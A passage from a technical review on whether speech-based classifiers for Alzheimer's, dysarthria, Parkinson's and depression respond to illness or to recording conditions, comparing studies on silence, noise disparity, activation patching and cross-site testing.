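Identifying a signal that the classifier uses requires changing that signal in the input. Zhao and colleagues came close to this when they added pauses and hesitations to the transcripts while keeping the recordings and the other words the same. All five models in which they selected neurons then classified fewer speakers as impaired. The share fell from 65% to 52% in Kimi-Audio and from 50% to 10% in Qwen2.5-Omni. If the models treated each written pause as a sign of impairment, one would expect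 the share to rise. But the researchers also added an explanation of the symbols to every prompt, including those for healthy speakers, and that alone could have shifted the classification threshold.

A cleaner experiment would follow the design proposed above for spectral flux. The investigator would lengthen the pauses, keep the words and the prompt unchanged, and check whether holding the selected neurons at their original activations prevents any rise in the log-odds of impairment. With the Pitt corpus, the investigator would have to choose the added silence carefully, because the silent parts of its recordings can themselves reveal the diagnosis.

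## Do speech classifiers respond to the illness or to the recording?

The silence in the Pitt recordings is enough to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the Cookie Theft descriptions and got 97.2% of the diagnoses right. They then cut out everything anyone said, joined up the silent stretches and trained a new classifier on those. Its accuracy was 98.9%. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.)

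The table compares these results with those from other recordings of the same picture task. The organisers of ADReSS and its larger successor, ADReSSo, had already reduced the noise and equalised the volume of the Pitt recordings they selected. The Mandarin recordings come from a separate study in Shanghai.

| Recordings | Whole recording | Participant's speech only | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
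| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after noise reduction and volume equalising | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | – | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | – | 61.3% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the extra accuracy on the original recordings to background noise and other features of the recording environment. Silence also contains breathing, which noise reduction could remove along with the background noise. But the Mandarin recordings contain breathing too, and their silence was of little use to a classifier.

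Each figure in the table comes from a newly trained classifier. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the participants' speech, then tested it on the interviewers' speech. It identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time in the Pitt corpus and 64.1% in the Mandarin one, so it must have been responding to something other than the participant's voice. The obvious candidate is the room or the microphone, but interviewers may also speak differently to people with dementia. Liu and colleagues don't mention excluding interviews whose participants were in the training data, so the classifier may partly have recognised the background sound of individual sessions.

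### Silence in other clinical corpora

Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, had already found a similar problem in two collections of dysarthric speech. Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the speech muscles, caused by damage to the nervous system. They trained seven kinds of classifier separately on speech and non-speech segments. One network that took spectrograms as input classified 71.1% of TORGO's speakers correctly from speech and 100% from non-speech.

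The estimated signal-to-noise ratio was about 6 decibels lower for dysarthric speakers than for controls in TORGO, and 11 decibels lower in UA-Speech. A weak voice lowers the ratio in any room, so this difference alone doesn't prove that the dysarthric speakers were recorded in noisier rooms. *XPPG-PCA* (2025), a study of speech severity, notes that such estimates track severity in oral and laryngeal cancer, where the illness changes how the energy of speech is distributed.

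In *All I Hear is Noise?* (September 2026), Jouaiti and Ma extended the silence test to five corpora. They trained boosted trees on the first second of each recording, its silent segments or the whole recording. As input features, they used eGeMAPS, the 6,373 acoustic measures in ComParE, or wav2vec 2.0 embeddings. The table gives the F1 scores for the embeddings, weighted by class size.

| Corpus | What the trees predict | First second | Silence | Full recording | Silence after noise reduction |
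|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the trees predicted where each recording was made. Their high score from silence is therefore unsurprising, and it confirms that the embeddings retain information about the recording site.

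The results for the four clinical tasks are mixed. Jouaiti and Ma write that silence frequently matched or beat the full recording across all the datasets, but on the original recordings in the Parkinson's corpora it never did, with any of the three kinds of input. After noise reduction, it did so only for MDVR-KCL with ComParE (0.87 against 0.73). On the original Neurovoz recordings, it came close with eGeMAPS (0.68 against 0.69) and ComParE (0.71 against 0.72). Neurovoz participants were reportedly all recorded with the same equipment in the same surroundings, so matching the recording conditions evidently doesn't guarantee that silence is uninformative.

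The depression result is weaker than it looks. Only 66 of the 275 DAIC-WOZ participants were depressed, so labelling everyone "not depressed" would give a weighted F1 of about 0.66. The trees using ComParE did no better, scoring 0.66 on full recordings and 0.67 on silence. The first second and the full interview also received identical scores in five of six comparisons, including those after noise reduction. This is strange enough that it would be worth checking for a processing error.

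The test groups were also small. Jouaiti and Ma reserved about 20% of the speakers for testing, which is three people in TORGO and seven or eight in MDVR-KCL. With ComParE, the score for MDVR-KCL silence rose from 0.52 to 0.87 after noise reduction, which may be due more to the size of the test group than to the recordings. Schu and colleagues tested every TORGO speaker in turn and found that a small network trained on unmodified wav2vec 2.0 embeddings classified only 57.8% of speakers correctly from non-speech, far below the 0.90 above. The studies also used different classifiers, so the test split may not explain the whole difference.

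The "silence" may also contain speech. Jouaiti and Ma's software counted a segment as speech only if its speech score reached 0.8, and they lowered this threshold only when the software found no speech at all. Faint or slurred speech, which dysarthric speakers would produce more of, could score below the threshold and be counted as silence.

### What loudness could mean

Jouaiti and Ma also calculated SHAP values for TORGO, and measures of loudness ranked highest in the trees trained on eGeMAPS. Suppose the trees do rely on loudness, as this ranking suggests. A recording can be quiet because the speaker has a weak voice, a common sign of dysarthria, or because someone set up the microphone differently. The following made-up example starts with speech at 60 decibels and background noise at 30.

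| Change | Speech in the recording | Background in the recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 dB | 30 dB |
| Speaker's voice is half as strong | 54 dB | 30 dB |
| Microphone gain is halved | 54 dB | 24 dB |
| Speaker sits twice as far from the microphone | 54 dB | 30 dB |

The loudness of the speech is the same in the last three rows, so even a perfectly accurate importance score for loudness could not distinguish them. The background level differs when the gain changes, but a weak voice and a distant speaker still look alike. To separate those two, the investigator needs to know the distance, for example by fixing it with a headset microphone.

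Jouaiti and Ma equalised the average power of the recordings and trained new trees. The F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.82 before, and the leading measures were now the variability of the first formant and of the third MFCC. Trees trained without differences in overall loudness can therefore perform as well as the original ones. As with removing hum from the toy dataset and retraining, this doesn't show that the original trees would perform as well without those differences.

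The silence was still informative after equalising, with an F1 score of 0.92. Equalising could itself have contributed to this if it was applied to each recording before the silence was cut out. In the example, doubling the amplitude of the weak speaker's recording restores the speech to 60 decibels but also raises the background to 36. The silence would then be louder for people with weak voices, even if everyone had sat in the same room.

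Other researchers have taken loudness as a sign of illness. Deng, Luz and de la Fuente Garcia (2025), in *An interpretable speech foundation model for depression detection*, found that their model associated reduced loudness and pitch with depression, which they note matches clinical findings. In *MF-GCN* (2025), which combines voice with facial expressions and eye movements, the depressed group was louder and higher-pitched than the controls. That study also offers a clinical explanation, that stress and anxiety may tighten the vocal folds.

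Both explanations could be correct, since depressed people differ from one another. But if researchers can explain an effect in either direction as a symptom, agreement with clinical knowledge does little to rule out that the model is responding to the microphone. Deng and colleagues would have stronger evidence if the model's scores changed when they altered the strength of the voice and left the background unchanged.

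### Sufficient is not the same as used

A classifier retrained on silence shows that silence contains enough information to predict the diagnosis, but a classifier trained on full recordings may not use that information. In the toy dataset, a new network trained only on breathiness would classify 80 of the 100 recordings correctly, but the original network doesn't use breathiness at all.

Audio classifiers can learn to rely on background sounds in their training recordings. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes classifiers trained on five pairs of sounds, with one sound in each pair serving as a misleading context for the other. The researchers tested each classifier with and without the context. Removing it significantly reduced performance for four pairs, including applause with laughter and birds with wind. For the fifth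 pair, a dog and a clock, they found no evidence that the classifier had learned to rely on the context.

A classifier that uses full recordings could still be responding to recording conditions even if the silent parts alone don't predict the illness. Echoes and the microphone's frequency response change how speech sounds but may leave little trace when nobody is talking.

Jouaiti and Ma trained tree classifiers on the first second of each recording and tested them on full recordings, where they scored between 0.65 and 0.84. This shows that whatever the trees learned from the opening second is also present later. Training the trees on full recordings and testing them on silence would be more informative about whether they use the background. Liu and colleagues came closer to this when they trained a classifier on participants' speech and tested it on interviewers' speech, which shared the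 same background.

### Changing the background after training

A more direct test is to swap the backgrounds of patients and controls and run the trained classifier again. In the toy dataset, swapping the two groups' hum values would reduce the network's accuracy from 90% to 10%. Removing hum from every recording would reduce it to 50%, but that could also happen if altering the recordings disrupted the network's predictions. An accuracy well below 50% would be hard to explain unless the classifier used the background.

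No one appears to have published this exchange for a classifier trained on a real clinical corpus. The closest experiment is in Amiri and Kodrasi (2024), *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*. They took clean Spanish recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 controls, and added a different background noise to each group, such as kitchen noise for the controls and living-room noise for the patients. They trained classifiers on these recordings, then tested the same classifiers on new speakers with and without the noise.

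| Speech-to-noise ratio | Classifier | Accuracy with the noise | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB for both groups | Trained from scratch on spectrograms | 99.9% | 54.1% |
| 20 dB for both groups | wav2vec 2.0 embeddings | 98.1% | 70.3% |
| 40 dB for both groups | Trained from scratch on spectrograms | 84.8% | 77.2% |
| 40 dB for both groups | wav2vec 2.0 embeddings | 82.9% | 81.5% |
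| 20 dB for controls, 40 dB for patients | Trained from scratch on spectrograms | 99.5% | 51.3% |
| 20 dB for controls, 40 dB for patients | wav2vec 2.0 embeddings | 95.5% | 53.6% |

The voices were the same in both tests, so the classifiers in the rows with large drops must have used the noise. At 20 decibels, the speech had 100 times the power of the noise, so a recording doesn't have to sound bad to contain a strong shortcut. At 40 decibels, the classifier with wav2vec 2.0 embeddings hardly depended on the noise.

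As a remedy, Amiri and Kodrasi exchanged noise between the groups during training. They added noise from a randomly chosen patient to each control's recording, and vice versa, scaling it so that each noise had the same strength relative to the speech in both groups. With both groups at 20 decibels, this raised accuracy on clean speech from 54.1% to 68.3% for the spectrogram classifier and from 70.3% to 77.5% for the other. Those results required the exact noise signals. When they estimated the noise from the pauses, as they would have to with a real corpus, both classifiers still did about nine points better with the noise than without it.

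Noise reduction is a less reliable remedy than the Pitt results suggest. In *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026) added a different background noise to the recordings of each of four emotions. A classifier trained and tested on the clean speech was 59.3% accurate. Classifiers trained and tested on noisy recordings processed with either of two noise-reduction programs were about 75% accurate. The emotion in the voices could not alone explain the higher accuracy, so the programs must have left traces of the original noise or introduced distortions that depended on it. Similar traces or distortions could explain some of the 82% accuracy on the noise-reduced Pitt recordings.

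Zhao and colleagues left open whether recording quality affects the answers of audio-language models. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, found that it does for Kimi-Audio. They gave the model the original Pitt recordings and DementiaBank's noise-reduced versions, without training it on either. Noise reduction raised the F1 score for recognising dementia from 0.67 to 0.73 but lowered the score for recognising controls from 0.66 to 0.45, because the model classified more people as having dementia. The shift was larger when the model also received a transcript. A clinic could therefore change the model's answers by changing its audio software, even though the model did not learn a shortcut from the Pitt diagnoses.

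### Patching the silent stretches

An investigator could test how a recording's background affects a classifier's score by copying activations from the silent moments of a healthy control's recording into a patient's, leaving the activations during speech unchanged. If the score moved towards "healthy", the classifier would depend on something in those activations. Copying activations from another patient with the same background would be a useful comparison.

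In encoders such as wav2vec 2.0, attention layers mix information from different moments, so activations deep in the network at a silent moment also contain information about the surrounding speech. Patching in a control speaker's activations at that depth would also transfer some information about the control's voice. It would be safer to replace the silent audio first and see whether the score changes. The investigator could then restore the original activations one layer at a time to find which layers carry the effect.

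This kind of patching does not seem to have been tried on a clinical speech classifier, but researchers have used the basic technique on other audio networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) copies activations between recordings in a network that recognises everyday sounds, to see which activations raise the score for "vacuum cleaner". *Represented but Ignored* (2026) uses patching to study how audio-language models process tone of voice. Patching a late layer at the position where the model gives its answer shifted the answer as expected, but patching the first layer at that position had almost no effect. Patching every position at once could push the answer the wrong way, so a clinical study would need to compare several layers and positions.

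### Recordings from another site

Researchers have tested many classifiers on recordings from another site, where accuracy should fall if a classifier relies on the acoustics of the original clinic's room. Wihlborg, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating pretrained speech embedding systems for dysarthria detection across heterogenous datasets*, found that accuracy for Parkinson's disease fell from 79.6% to 51.1% when classifiers trained on Neurovoz were tested on EWA, a Slovak corpus, instead of on Neurovoz. For classifiers trained on EWA, it fell from 60.3% on EWA to 54.1% on Neurovoz. But the two corpora are also in different languages, so these drops do not establish that the classifiers relied on recording conditions.

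Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?*, tried to separate such changes. They trained simple classifiers on eGeMAPS and on the embeddings of nine speech encoders. Compared with ordinary testing within a corpus, balanced accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 points on a second recording of the same speakers, 12.5 points under different recording conditions and 16.3 points in another language and corpus. The speakers also changed in the second comparison, so the recording conditions may not account for the whole 12.5-point drop. Noise can also hide real signs of illness, which may explain why classifiers trained on the cleaner recordings lost more accuracy on the noisy ones than classifiers trained on the noisy recordings lost on the cleaner ones.

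Good results at another site are also open to interpretation. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on several versions of the Pitt corpus and tested them on the Lu corpus, an independent collection of 56 Cookie Theft recordings. Training on the original, noisy version gave the best result, a macro-F1 of 0.74. That classifier can't have relied only on the peculiarities of Pitt's recording rooms, even though these are enough to classify Pitt's own recordings almost perfectly. Sun and colleagues kept the pretrained encoder fixed, whereas Liu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs, so the two classifiers may well use different signals.

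The classifier might still have relied on age. In the Pitt corpus, people aged 75 or over made 38% of the recordings from patients but 8% of those from controls. An older-sounding voice could therefore predict the diagnosis, both in this corpus and at any other site where the patients were older than the controls.

Kopar and colleagues also tested whether classifiers trained to detect Parkinson's disease respond specifically to that illness. They ran the classifiers on data from a German study of 18 Parkinson's patients, 36 people with dementia and matched controls for each group. Only nine of 540 combinations of encoder, training data and speaking task separated the Parkinson's patients from their controls at least moderately well, and with so many combinations tested, some of the nine may have done so by chance. All nine gave the people with dementia probabilities of Parkinson's disease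 similar to those they gave the Parkinson's patients.
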